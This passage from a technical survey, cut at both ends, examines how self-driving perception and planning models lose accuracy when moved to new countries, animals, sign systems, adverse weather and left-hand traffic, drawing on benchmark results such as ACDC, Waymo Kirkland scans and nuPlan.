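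Sharma and colleagues attribute the 27-point gain to the change of viewpoint. The images come from fixed cameras mounted high above the street, so vehicles look smaller and hide one another more often than in most COCO photographs. The gain therefore doesn't measure how different Indian vehicles are, and the same further training on overhead images from Berlin might have helped almost as much. The comparison also leaves out auto-rickshaws, because COCO has no class for them.

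On the full set of 14 vehicle classes, the detectors found three-wheelers reliably after the further training. They also did well on vans and tempo-travellers, a type of large passenger van, even though the training data had relatively few of either. Accuracy was lower for minibuses, which were rare and looked much like buses, and for hatchbacks and saloons, which were common but resembled other cars. Labelled examples can therefore teach a detector to recognise an unfamiliar vehicle well if the vehicle looks distinctive, and confusing similar types matters less for planning than missing a vehicle.

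Images of animals are much harder to collect than images of vehicles. *RoadscapesQA* (Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh, 2026) contains almost 9,000 labelled images from five hours of driving on city streets, village roads and highways in southern India. The labels cover 16,594 cars and 1,217 rickshaws, but only 26 animals. Even where animals often share the road, ordinary driving yields too few to train a detector or measure how many animals it misses.

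General vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are not limited to a fixed list of classes, but their answers can still be wrong. Iyer and colleagues tested four such models, including GPT-4o, without further training. A text-similarity check flagged between 51 and 62 percent of the models' answers about an object's class or colour as wrong. The check is crude and newer models have overtaken those tested, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

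### Signs with a new look, a new meaning or an unknown language

A sign with a familiar meaning may have an unfamiliar design. *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of no-overtaking signs, which differ between China and the United States. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, the shape of give-way signs in Europe and North America. A model trained on data from those regions might recognise that the Japanese sign controls priority but miss that it requires a full stop.

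A familiar sign or light can also mean something different in a new place. A red circle around the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in Germany but 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour, in Britain. Drivers may generally turn right at a red light after a full stop in the United States, but not in most of Europe. Recognition scores do not reveal such errors, because the model identifies the sign or light correctly. The driving system has to determine its location and apply the local rules, so more training images would not help.

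Unknown languages matter less when a sign's shape shows what it means. The stop signs that Zhao, Ma and colleagues show from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia all include local text, but a model can learn to recognise many stop signs without reading it. But it must read the small plates that limit a parking ban to certain hours or exempt buses from a no-entry sign. A model that recognises only the main symbol will apply the wrong rule.

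*Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) notes that road signs still typically differ between countries, although the Vienna Convention has helped unify them. It proposes a way to recognise signs without training on local images, by comparing a sign on the road with clean template images, which could come from an official list. The comparison is difficult because signs on real roads may be blurred or damaged.

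### Measured losses on foreign signs

Early results on foreign signs were poor. Zhao, Ma and colleagues combined ten datasets and kept 46 categories of sign that many countries share. They trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on signs from China and Slovenia, and it correctly classified only 52 percent of signs from elsewhere and 21 percent of American signs. Their own model, TSCLIP, reached 77 percent on average and 54 percent on American signs.

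TSCLIP builds on CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text. The researchers trained CLIP further on signs and their descriptions, mixing some of its original weights back in after each round to preserve its more general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from starting with CLIP, since ordinary further training of CLIP already reached 72 percent.

By 2026, the losses were much smaller. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images in 454 categories for *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. For each regional test, they removed the test dataset and all other images from that region before training. The table compares accuracy in percent.

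| Test signs from | ResNet50, trained on China and Slovenia (2024) | TSCLIP, trained on China and Slovenia (2024) | ResNet50, trained on other regions worldwide (2026) | CLIP, trained on other regions worldwide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 60.0 | 87.1 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| Iran | 67.8 | 88.8 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| Turkey | 33.1 | 72.3 | 90.2 | 97.7 |
| Belgium | 74.4 | 78.7 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Russia | 57.1 | 81.1 | 93.1 | 94.5 |
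| United States | 21.2 | 53.7 | 90.7 | 95.5 |

The two papers' tests differ, but the newer test has about ten times as many categories, so it is unlikely to be easier. Broader training data seems to be the main reason for the improvement, because the same ResNet50 design's score rose from 21 to 91 percent on American signs.

The number of countries probably matters more than the number of images. In another experiment, Zhao, Ma and colleagues trained on signs from Russia and the United States, which supplied four times as many images as China and Slovenia. ResNet50's average accuracy on the six test sets common to both experiments rose only from about 58 to 60 percent, so adding many more images from two countries evidently does little for accuracy on signs in a third.

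The high scores from 2026 apply mainly to categories that other countries also use. A classifier such as ResNet50 almost never chooses a category it has no training examples for. It scored 91 percent on American signs, so at most about 9 percent of the test images showed a category absent from the rest of the world's data. A model could misclassify a sign unique to one country every time, and its average score would hardly change.

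Recognising an entirely new sign from a description alone is much harder. Zhao, Qi and colleagues tested three vision-language models without training them on signs. The models classified 7 to 14 percent of the signs correctly when given only the category names, and 10 to 18 percent when also given descriptions of scenes and traffic rules. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

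Adding descriptions can lower accuracy if the model did not train with them. After training on category names, CLIP classified 95.5 percent of signs correctly, but only 67.4 percent when scene and rule descriptions were added at test time. When it had trained with the descriptions, it reached 95.8 percent. A developer who wants to adapt a finished model to a new country by describing that country's signs should therefore first test whether the descriptions lower its accuracy.

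### Finding signs and traffic lights in the whole scene

Zhao, Qi and colleagues also got their 2026 results from images already cropped to the sign, while a car has to find the sign first. Small signs are harder to recognise even when cropped. For signs less than 30 pixels across, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 87.7 percent, and CLIP's from 95.3 to 93.1. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 60 centimetres wide is 30 pixels wide at a distance of 20 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it needs to recognise the sign from farther away, when the sign is less than 30 pixels wide.

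The Indian results suggest that finding signs is a bigger problem than naming them. The Cityscapes-trained model had an IoU of 19 percent for traffic signs in India, compared with 60 percent for the model trained there. Billboards may explain part of the low score, since even the India-trained model often confused them with signs. For example, if the real signs in a scene cover 100 pixels, and a model finds 60 of them but also labels 200 pixels of billboard as sign, its IoU is 60 / 300, or 20 percent, although it found more than half of the sign area.

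Traffic lights scored even lower. In India, the Cityscapes-trained model had an IoU of 8 on them, and the India-trained model had 38. On Cityscapes, the India-trained model scored 21 and the Cityscapes-trained model 67. Lights, like stop lines on a map, are so small that slight errors can lower their IoU sharply. These figures also don't measure whether a model can tell red from green, or a round light from an arrow. A model could outline every light perfectly and still misread the signal, so developers need to test that separately.

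### Volvo and the kangaroos

Animals can be hard to detect because of how they move as well as how they look. Volvo had already developed a system that detected large animals such as moose when it began studying kangaroos at the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra in 2015. It planned a system for Australia that would use radar and a camera to detect kangaroos and brake automatically. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), Volvo still had no reliable way to detect them after 18 months.

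David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo's hopping distorted the distance estimate because "when it's in the air it actually looks like it's further away". When it landed, it looked closer again. According to Digital Trends, Pickett also said that a kangaroo's shape is very different when it sits, stands or moves. *The future is autonomous*, a later account by the insurer Allianz, instead stresses how suddenly kangaroos change direction. These three separate problems affect distance estimation, recognition and prediction respectively.

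Volvo saw its self-driving cars' difficulty with kangaroos as a normal part of development, although headlines such as The Drive's *Volvo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Understand Kangaroos* could give the impression that a finished product had failed. CleanTechnica's *Kangaroos Are Confusing Volvo’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tech In Australia* (2017), which quotes a report by Engadget, reports that Volvo did not expect kangaroos to delay its production plans. At the time, the company hoped to sell self-driving cars by 2021. The problem still mattered for safety because kangaroos are involved in 80 percent of Australia's collisions with animals, according to an Australian motoring association cited in ITS International's *kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles*.

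ITS International also reports that the cars used the ground as a reference to judge an animal's distance. A simple calculation, which is not Volvo's published algorithm, illustrates how this can go wrong.

1. A level camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An animal standing on the road 20 metres away has its feet 1,000 × 1.4 / 20, or 70 pixels, below the horizon in the image.
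2. The animal jumps, and its feet are now half a metre above the road. They are only 0.9 metres below the camera, so they appear 1,000 × 0.9 / 20, or 45 pixels, below the horizon.
3. The system assumes that the feet are still on the ground. It calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.4 / 45, or about 31 metres.

In general, the estimate is

estimated distance = true distance × h / (h − z),

where h is the camera's height and z is the height of the feet above the road. A higher camera reduces the error. At 2.1 metres, roughly the height of Waymo's cameras, the same animal would appear to be about 26 metres away.

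The error also affects the estimated motion. An animal jumping half a metre high takes about a third of a second to rise and the same time to fall. If its real distance stays at 20 metres, it appears to move 11 metres away and then 11 metres back, at an average of about 125 kilometres per hour in each direction. A tracking system might reject this apparent movement as an error, or treat the animal as two different objects. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour would cover the 11-metre distance error in 0.4 seconds.

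Changes in posture can cause errors in a system that estimates distance from size. If the system uses a height of 1.5 metres for a kangaroo that is crouching at 1 metre, it will place an animal 20 metres away at 30 metres. More pictures of kangaroos in different postures could reduce this error. They would not correct the error from jumping, because the system could recognise the kangaroo and still calculate its distance as if its feet were on the road. Radar and LiDAR measure distance directly and avoid both errors, provided that they detect the animal and the system gives their measurements enough weight.

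### Collecting data on other animals

Later work on regional animals has mostly tried to make up for missing images. *Detecting Unsigned Physical Road Incidents from Driver-View Images* (2020) describes an earlier attempt to train a model on computer-generated images of kangaroos on the road. Such images can show a kangaroo in any posture at any distance, with exact labels. But the animation may not reproduce real fur, lighting or movement, so good results on generated images don't guarantee good results on a real road.

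Camels are a danger to drivers in Saudi Arabia. *Spot-the-Camel* (2023) found no existing dataset of labelled camel images, so it published one. These images can train a detector to recognise camels. To measure how early a car would detect one at night, a developer would also need recordings from moving vehicles, with known distances to the camels.

*Endangered Alert* (2024) trained models to detect the southern cassowary, a large flightless bird in Australia. The researchers had only 89 ordinary and 7 thermal images from other sources, so they collected more in the field and trained on automatic labels (pseudo-labels). They trained ten models as new data came in, each time with 4,000 to 6,000 field images, and ran an on-road trial in May and June 2024. This approach needs little manual labelling, but it can pass one model's mistakes on to the next. If the current model misses cassowaries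 half hidden by plants, the automatic labels will leave those birds out, and the next model may learn to ignore them.

Australian street data remains limited. Lyu, Berrio and colleagues (2025) released *SydneyScapes*, a set of 756 images from Sydney and nearby cities with every pixel labelled, because they saw a need for local data. The set is large enough to check how a model handles common Australian street scenes, but a small urban collection is unlikely to contain many kangaroos. A developer would need targeted recordings on rural roads, especially around dusk and dawn, when kangaroos are most active.

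## How much do night, rain, fog and snow cost a model trained in fair weather?

The loss of accuracy depends on the sensor, and for cameras it has fallen sharply. An early camera model trained in fair weather scored 13 to 19 mIoU points lower on real fog, night, rain and snow than models trained on those conditions. By 2026, a model that had learned from unlabelled bad-weather images scored 75.7 mIoU across all four conditions, about the same as good models trained with labels. Night is still the hardest condition for cameras. Darkness barely affects LiDAR, but rain lowered one LiDAR detector's AP on vehicles by 21 points.

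### What darkness and weather do to each sensor

A camera depends on outside light, whose photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the random variation is about √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight has noise of 1 percent, and one that collects 100 at night has noise of 10 percent. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a car crossing at 10 metres per second travels 33 centimetres. Headlights and street lamps add glare, and the areas between them may be too dark to show any detail.

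Fog lowers contrast, and more so with distance. Wu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *UniDA3D*, use a standard formula for the colour of each pixel:

foggy image = clear image × t + fog light × (1 − t).

In even fog, the share of light that reaches the camera without scattering is t = exp(−β × d), where d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. At a density of 0.02 per metre, or a visibility of about 150 metres, a car keeps 67 percent of its contrast at 20 metres, 37 percent at 50 metres and 14 percent at 100 metres.

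Rain streaks the image, but drops on the lens or windscreen can do more harm because each one distorts the same patch of the view until it moves. Wet roads also reflect lights and buildings.

LiDAR needs no daylight, as the nuScenes night test showed. But in fog, the pulse weakens on the way out and again on the way back. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, only exp(−2 × 0.02 × 50), or 14 percent, of the light survives the round trip to a car 50 metres away, in addition to the usual loss with distance. A film of water can turn a surface into a partial mirror that sends the pulse elsewhere. Raindrops, spray from other vehicles and snowflakes send light back early, creating points where there is no solid object.

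Radar works in darkness, and it loses little in fog because the droplets are far smaller than its waves, which are about 4 millimetres long. It also measures speed directly, but its detail is coarse. A radar that can only separate objects at least 2 degrees apart may merge a pedestrian with a parked car 1.7 metres to the side at a distance of 50 metres. Radar can confirm that something is ahead, but it is much less able to identify it or find the edge of the road.

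### From Cityscapes to real bad weather

The main test for cameras is ACDC (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a set of 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. It uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can train a model on Cityscapes and test it directly on ACDC. Its training and test images come from separate areas, so models are not tested on places they saw in training.

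The table gives mIoU for DeepLabv2, an older segmentation network. The last column shows a model trained with ACDC's labels, from *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026).

| Condition | DeepLabv2, source-only | DeepLabv2, target-trained | Domain gap | LiDSeg, trained with ACDC labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.5 | 52.2 | 18.7 | 74.0 |
| Night | 30.1 | 45.4 | 15.3 | 64.6 |
| Rain | 44.5 | 57.6 | 13.1 | 78.6 |
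| Snow | 40.2 | 56.8 | 16.6 | 77.2 |

Models score lowest at night, but night doesn't have the largest domain gap, because even models trained on night images do badly. A small gap can therefore hide a serious problem, since training on labeled night images can't make up for the lack of light reaching the camera.

The labelling method also contributes to the low scores. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in each image, then used a fair-weather image of the same place and the original video to fill in much of the rest. This took 3.3 hours per image on average. The test therefore includes regions that a person could not identify from the dark or foggy image alone.

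The gaps reflect changes in camera and country as well as weather. Sakaridis and colleagues used a GoPro camera, mounted behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow and in front of it at night. A later version of ACDC adds labels for 1,503 fair-weather images from the same routes. A developer can use these to test one model on similar streets in good and bad conditions, which isolates most of the effect of weather.

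ACDC is harsher than typical adverse conditions because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their recordings in which the condition was intense. But each recording has only one condition, so the dataset lacks the harder case of rainy nights, which combine noise, glare and reflections.

### The state of camera models in 2026

Better networks closed part of the gap without any bad-weather training. SegFormer, a newer design, scored 56.8 mIoU on ACDC after training only on Cityscapes, compared with 38.0 for DeepLabv2. SegFormer scored 67.8 when trained on ACDC itself, so its gap was 11 points, compared with 17 for DeepLabv2.

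An adaptation method called MIC then reached 70.4 with a similar network and no ACDC labels. MIC hides parts of each unlabelled image and trains the model to predict the labels of those parts from their surroundings. It could beat the target-trained model because that model learned from only 1,600 ACDC images, while MIC trained on the same images without labels plus 2,975 labelled images from Cityscapes.

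In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the score to 75.7. They gave MIC a new backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. The backbone is a smaller version of DINOv3, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained the full model on a very large collection of images without labels and derived the smaller versions from it.

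ICM also adds a training step for background classes such as road, pavement and sky:

1. A slowly updated copy of the model, the teacher, labels a bad-weather image.
2. The method divides the image into 64 patches and ranks those of each class by how clearly the teacher preferred its first choice of label to its second.
3. It copies pixels from clear patches onto unclear ones, but only where both have the same label.
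4. The model learns to give the altered image the same labels as the original.

The model thus learns to recognize a road that is dry in one place and wet in another. This step added 1.3 to 2 points, so most of the 5-point gain over MIC probably came from the DINOv3 backbone.

The IoU for individual classes shows where the improvement matters. The first two columns are for SegFormer.

| Class | Source-only | Target-trained | ICM |
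|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 37.4 | 74.2 | 83.5 |
| Road | 80.5 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Person | 57.4 | 64.2 | 77.2 |
| Car | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.3 |
| Traffic light | 57.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 |
| Vegetation | 79.0 | 88.5 | 78.1 |
| Sky | 87.6 | 96.2 | 77.4 |
| Mean of 19 classes | 56.8 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

The source-only model, which had no bad-weather training, lost more on pavements than on cars or any other class. Pavements look much like roads when they are wet or under snow. ICM more than recovered that loss, but it scored 10 points lower than the source-only model on sky. ICM's result is better for driving than its mean score implies, because confusing pavement with road can put a car among pedestrians, while confusing dark trees with the sky rarely affects planning.

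Progress is slowest at night. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute ICM's gains mainly to fog and snow and suspect that it helps less in severe darkness. In *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026), a model that combines two large pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, and used no ACDC images in training scored 83.7 mIoU in fog, 75.3 in snow and only 57.9 at night.

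Leta and colleagues offer a physical reason why night is harder for a network than fog, rain or snow. Those three tend to change an image's channels together, with a correlation above 0.8, so a network can correct them in a fairly uniform way. At night the correlation is only about 0.5, because noise and patchy artificial light affect each part of the image differently. Training only on night images does not solve the problem, since their models trained on all four conditions did up to 12 points better at night.

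Small differences between these scores mean little, because the choice of images can evidently shift a night score by almost 10 points. Leta and colleagues' models scored 55 to 56 mIoU on the 106 night images in the validation set, while the version they submitted for testing scored 64.6 on the 500 test images.

It is no longer certain that large pretrained models have trained only in fair weather. *Set Pivot Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that their huge training collections may include the target conditions, or even the test data. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a model that works in snow. But if they do, a high score on ACDC is weaker evidence that the model would cope with a condition that is rare in online photographs, such as spray at night.

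### Rain and LiDAR in Kirkland

Waymo's data allows an unusually clean comparison of place and weather. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *SPG*, trained PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, on data from California and Arizona, almost all of it dry. They tested it on data from those states and from Kirkland, Washington, separating the Kirkland scans into dry and rainy.

| Test data | Missing points per scan | Points per vehicle | Vehicle AP |
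|---|---|---|---|
| California and Arizona, almost all dry | 23,000 | 306 | 56.5 |
| Kirkland, dry | 25,100 | 304 | 56.0 |
| Kirkland, rain | 42,800 | 222 | 34.7 |

The move to Kirkland lowered the model's score by about half a point, and the rain lowered it by 21. The dry and rainy scans show different scenes, so these figures don't separate the two effects exactly, but the difference is far too large for this to matter much.

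Each scan can have up to 163,800 points. In Kirkland, rain removed about 13 percent of the points a dry scan would return, but 27 percent of those on vehicles. Xu and colleagues explain that water changes the surface of objects. Smooth, wet bodywork may well reflect more of the pulse away from the sensor than rough ground does.

The vehicle AP of PV-RCNN, a stronger detector, also fell, from 74.0 to 55.2. Pedestrian AP fell much further, from 65.3 to 24.5. A pedestrian returns few points even in dry weather, so losing some may leave too few to detect. But Xu and colleagues give no separate pedestrian score for dry Kirkland, so part of the pedestrian drop could come from the change of location rather than the weather.

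A difference between the tasks could explain why these losses seem to contradict the earlier Kirkland result, in which models that label LiDAR points lost at most 4.5 points of mIoU. A labelling test scores only the points that the sensor records, so a point lost to rain does not count as an error. A detector has to draw an accurate box around the whole object from whatever points remain.

### Snow

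ACDC's 1,000 snow images include both falling snow and snow on the ground. Overall scores in snow are now close to those in rain, but snow still makes it harder to tell the pavement from the road. On the validation images, Leta and colleagues' models had an IoU of about 74 for pavements in snow, compared with about 85 in fog. This comparison is rough because the snow and fog images show different streets.

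ACDC scores also don't measure whether a model can find the lanes under snow, one of the main problems of winter driving. The 19 classes include road but not lane markings, so a model can label a snow-covered road perfectly and still give the planner no information about where the lanes are. The car then has to rely on a stored map, the edges of the road or the tracks of other vehicles, which may not follow the marked lanes.

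### Synthetic weather as a test

Real images of bad weather are slow to collect and hard to label, so many researchers add synthetic weather to existing images. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes the two standard sets. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to the original Cityscapes images with a physical model based on each pixel's distance, and keeps the original labels. Rain Cityscapes adds rain streaks and haze. Both are still used, and *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests models on the most difficult version of each.

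Adding weather to existing images keeps the streets, cars and camera the same, so any loss comes from the weather. Leta and colleagues report scores for three fog densities, with visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The small network BiSeNetV2 fell from 69.1 mIoU in clear weather to 60.9, 58.8 and 54.2. The much larger Mask2Former fell from 83.5 to 76.2, 74.5 and 70.8. For both networks, the lightest fog caused more than half of the loss seen in the densest fog. Real recordings could hardly show this, because nobody can film the same traffic at different fog densities.

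Synthetic fog changes only the view through the air and leaves out the wet road, the drops on the windscreen, the headlights and the uneven density of fog banks. Sakaridis and colleagues found that a model trained on synthetic fog scored 45.6 mIoU on ACDC's real fog, slightly below the 46.4 of a network trained only on the clear images.

More recent training methods make better use of synthetic fog. Leta and colleagues trained LiDSeg to label a foggy image and reconstruct the clear version at the same time, then discarded the reconstruction part after training. The BiSeNetV2 version scored 53.5 and 50.4 on two small sets of real fog, ahead of earlier methods that had trained on real foggy images. On dense synthetic fog, the same design scored 74.2, only 2.5 points below its clear-weather score. Different streets and cameras explain some of the gap of more than 20 points between synthetic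 and real fog, but the synthetic score clearly doesn't predict accuracy in real fog. The model had also trained on fog produced by the same formula as the synthetic test fog.

Synthetic night may be even less realistic. Wu and colleagues made synthetic night, rain and haze versions of nuScenes to test camera-based 3D detectors. StreamPETR scored 26.8 mAP at night, 34.3 in rain and 41.5 in haze. Their adaptation method raised these scores to 45.0, 45.3 and 46.9, nearly closing the gap between night and the other conditions. On ACDC's real images, by contrast, scores at night remain far below those in other conditions. A likely reason is that the darkening software starts from a daylight photograph, in which every pedestrian is visible, and may preserve details that a real camera would lose.

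The labels can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues warn that the conversion may distort the appearance and shape of objects, so they did not train on the original boxes in the converted images, but the test still uses those boxes. Their fair-weather training set is also not purely fair-weather, since it has as many frames as the full nuScenes training set, which includes real rain and night.

Synthetic weather is best for finding how dense rain, fog or snow must get before a model starts to fail, and for comparing two versions of a model. Only real recordings can show whether a model is accurate enough to drive.

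### A new climate is more than new weather

Climate affects how a city looks even in clear weather. A model moved from Phoenix to Oslo would encounter different trees, road surfaces worn by frost and studded tyres, and pedestrians in thick coats and hoods. Grit and old snow can cover lane markings for days after the weather clears. ACDC mixes some of these effects with the effect of snow, since its snow images also show winter clothing and bare trees.

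The result from Kirkland in dry weather suggests that such differences matter little for detecting vehicles with LiDAR, at least between parts of the United States. It may not apply to cameras, which depend more on colour and texture, and it does not cover pedestrians in winter clothes.

Climate also determines how often each condition occurs. Suppose a model makes one serious error per 1,000 kilometres in dry weather and ten in heavy rain. In a city where 2 percent of driving is in heavy rain, the average is 0.98 + 0.2, or about 1.2 errors per 1,000 kilometres. In a city where 15 percent is, the average is 0.85 + 1.5, or about 2.4, which is double the rate even though the model performs the same in each condition.

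The same applies to events that may be missing from the training set, such as black ice, dust storms and flooded streets. Flooding was the hazard behind the San Antonio recall discussed later. A model's average performance on ordinary rainy days would not show how it handles water deep enough to stop a car, because a flooded road looks much like a wet one in most images.

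## Does a model trained where traffic keeps right work where it keeps left?

Driving side seems to have little effect on how well a model recognises cars and people, but a model that chooses a path can steer into oncoming traffic. A planner trained in Las Vegas lost 60 to 69 percent of its score in Singapore, the only city in the test with left-hand traffic. Driving side probably explains a small part of such losses. When researchers mirrored Singapore's road map so that traffic kept right, another model recovered only about an eighth of its loss. Some newer models trained only on roads where traffic keeps right drive just as well in Singapore, probably because they follow the lane directions on a map.

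### What changes and what stays the same

A car looks much the same in a mirror, so a detector should recognize it whether traffic keeps right or left. Many detectors have also already trained on cars in mirrored positions, because developers routinely mirror some training images at random.

Switching the side of the road changes where things are relative to the car. On a two-way street in Boston, oncoming traffic is on the driver's left, and the nearer kerb and most signs are on the right. In Singapore, these positions are reversed. Drivers cross oncoming traffic when turning left in Boston and when turning right in Singapore, and traffic goes round roundabouts in opposite directions in the two cities.

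A model can learn these patterns even if its only task is detection. A distant car may cover too few pixels to distinguish its front from its back. A detector trained in Boston could rely on position instead and treat any car on the left as approaching. In Singapore, it might then draw the box in the right place but with the heading wrong by 180 degrees, and the motion forecast would have the car moving the wrong way. Developers need to check headings separately because IoU can't detect this error: a box turned by 180 degrees still overlaps the true box completely.

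### Describing a scene and choosing an action

In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested perception and planning together. They collected 3,847 hours of front-camera video from 63 countries and regions and trained small vision-language models to answer questions about it. They trained one model only on video from countries where traffic keeps right and tested it where traffic keeps left. The table compares its scores, out of 100, with those of the same model trained and tested on all regions and those of a version trained in China and tested in the United States, where traffic also keeps right.

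| Ability | All regions | Right-hand to left-hand | China to United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description and risk level | 89.2 | 89.2 | 87.3 |
| Class of road users | 86.2 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Spatial perception overall | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| Choice of driving behaviour | 29.5 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Planning overall | 51.2 | 58.5 | 59.7 |

Scene understanding and spatial perception hardly changed when traffic switched sides, but the model chose the correct driving behaviour much less often. The overall planning score still rose because it also covers the predicted path over the next few seconds. That path depends little on which side traffic keeps to, since a car usually continues in its lane for that long.

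Wang, Chu and colleagues conclude that a change of traffic direction affects planning more than perception, but most of the drop in performance seems to come from moving a model to an unfamiliar country. Traffic keeps right in both China and the United States, yet the model moved from one to the other did almost as badly at choosing a behaviour as a model moved between countries with opposite traffic directions.

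The high perception scores also call for some caution because they partly measure agreement with two models. Another vision-language model wrote the scene descriptions and risk levels used as correct answers, and an existing detector labelled the road users.

### Planning and forecasting in Singapore

In a 2024 study, Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner called UrbanDriver to imitate human drivers in Las Vegas and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. UrbanDriver receives a list of road users and a lane map instead of camera images, so the results don't include errors from a camera-based perception model.

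The researchers scored the planner from 0 to 1 on three tests. In the open-loop test, the car follows the human driver's recorded path, and the score measures how closely the planned path matches it. In the two closed-loop tests, the simulated car follows the plan, and the score covers collisions, leaving the road, entering oncoming lanes, progress, speed and comfort. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in the non-reactive test and adjust their speed to the traffic ahead in the reactive one.

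| Test city | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The paper reports that the open-loop score drops by 53.8 percent, the non-reactive score by 35.1 percent and the reactive score by 41.5 percent. These figures match the average over Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. For Singapore alone, the three scores drop by 69, 60 and 68 percent, respectively.

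Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the poor result in Singapore to left-hand traffic. This is plausible because entering an oncoming lane can halve a scene's closed-loop score or reduce it to zero. But the planner also lost 32 to 55 percent in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right, so other differences between cities matter too. The researchers had no model trained in Singapore for comparison.

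Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024), in *UniTraj*, tested a model that forecasts where other vehicles will go. They trained a model called AutoBot on 10,000 examples from each of three nuPlan cities in turn. AutoBot receives two seconds of movement and a lane map, and proposes six possible paths for the next six seconds. The error is

error = d + (1 − p)²,

where d is the distance in metres between the end of the best path and the vehicle's true position, and p is the probability that the model gave to that path. If the best path ends 2 metres away and had a probability of 40 percent, the error is 2.36.

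| Trained in | Error in Pittsburgh | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The model trained in Singapore had the highest average error, which Feng and colleagues expected because traffic there keeps left. However, the Boston-trained model did worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, even though traffic keeps right in both Boston and Pittsburgh.

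Comparing models tested in the same city is fairer. In Boston, the Singapore-trained model's error was 0.8 higher than the Pittsburgh-trained model's, and in Pittsburgh it was 0.8 higher than the Boston-trained model's. The model trained on left-hand traffic did worse both times, but Singapore was the only left-hand city, so something else unusual about it could also explain the difference.

### Head-on collisions and a mirrored map

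*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* comes closer to isolating the effect of driving side. The researchers trained driving policies, models that repeatedly choose a car's next movement, to imitate drivers in one nuPlan city, then tested them in simulations of another. The policies receive the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges.

A policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston. In one scene where it controlled four cars, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its goal. A policy trained in Boston made the opposite mistake in Singapore. Two cars approaching each other started in their correct lanes on the left, then both drifted right towards the middle of the road and collided.

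Most failures were less dramatic. The table shows the percentage of nine-second scenes in which a car failed to reach its goal, before and after applying the adaptation method described below. Cars that both collided and left the road count in two columns.

| Move | Adaptation | All failures | Left the road | Collided | Only ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | None | 57.7 | 36.0 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
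| Boston to Singapore | Practice on map | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Singapore to Boston | None | 63.3 | 26.9 | 11.2 | 33.3 |
| Singapore to Boston | Practice on map | 13.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 9.7 |

The collision rates may understate the danger, because the same policy controlled every moving vehicle. Two cars that are both on the wrong side can pass each other safely, but in real traffic only one of them would be on the wrong side.

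To estimate how much of the loss comes from driving side, the researchers mirrored the Singapore map and its traffic so that cars kept right. The Boston-trained policy reached its goal in 42.3 percent of scenes on the original map and 44.0 percent on the mirrored one. A policy trained in Singapore reached its goal in 55.5 percent of scenes on the original map, so mirroring recovered only 1.7 of the 13.2 points lost, or 13 percent. For the move from Singapore to Boston, mirroring recovered 8 percent of the loss.

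This is the best estimate here of how driving side affects planning, because a mirrored map keeps Singapore's road shapes and has no lettering that would appear backwards. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from those shapes. In one example, the Boston-trained policy ran off the road because Singapore's lanes were narrower.

Even if driving side accounts for only a small share of the loss, it can be dangerous. If it caused an extra failure in 1.7 percent of nine-second scenes, the model would have about one extra failure every nine minutes of driving.

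### Practising on the new city's map

The paper's adaptation method, NOMAD, needs a lane map of the new city and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers. It has four steps:

1. The researchers train a policy to imitate drivers in the source city.
2. They place simulated cars on the lanes of the target city's map and give each a goal to reach. In the main test, 3,200 map sections gave 25,600 practice scenes.
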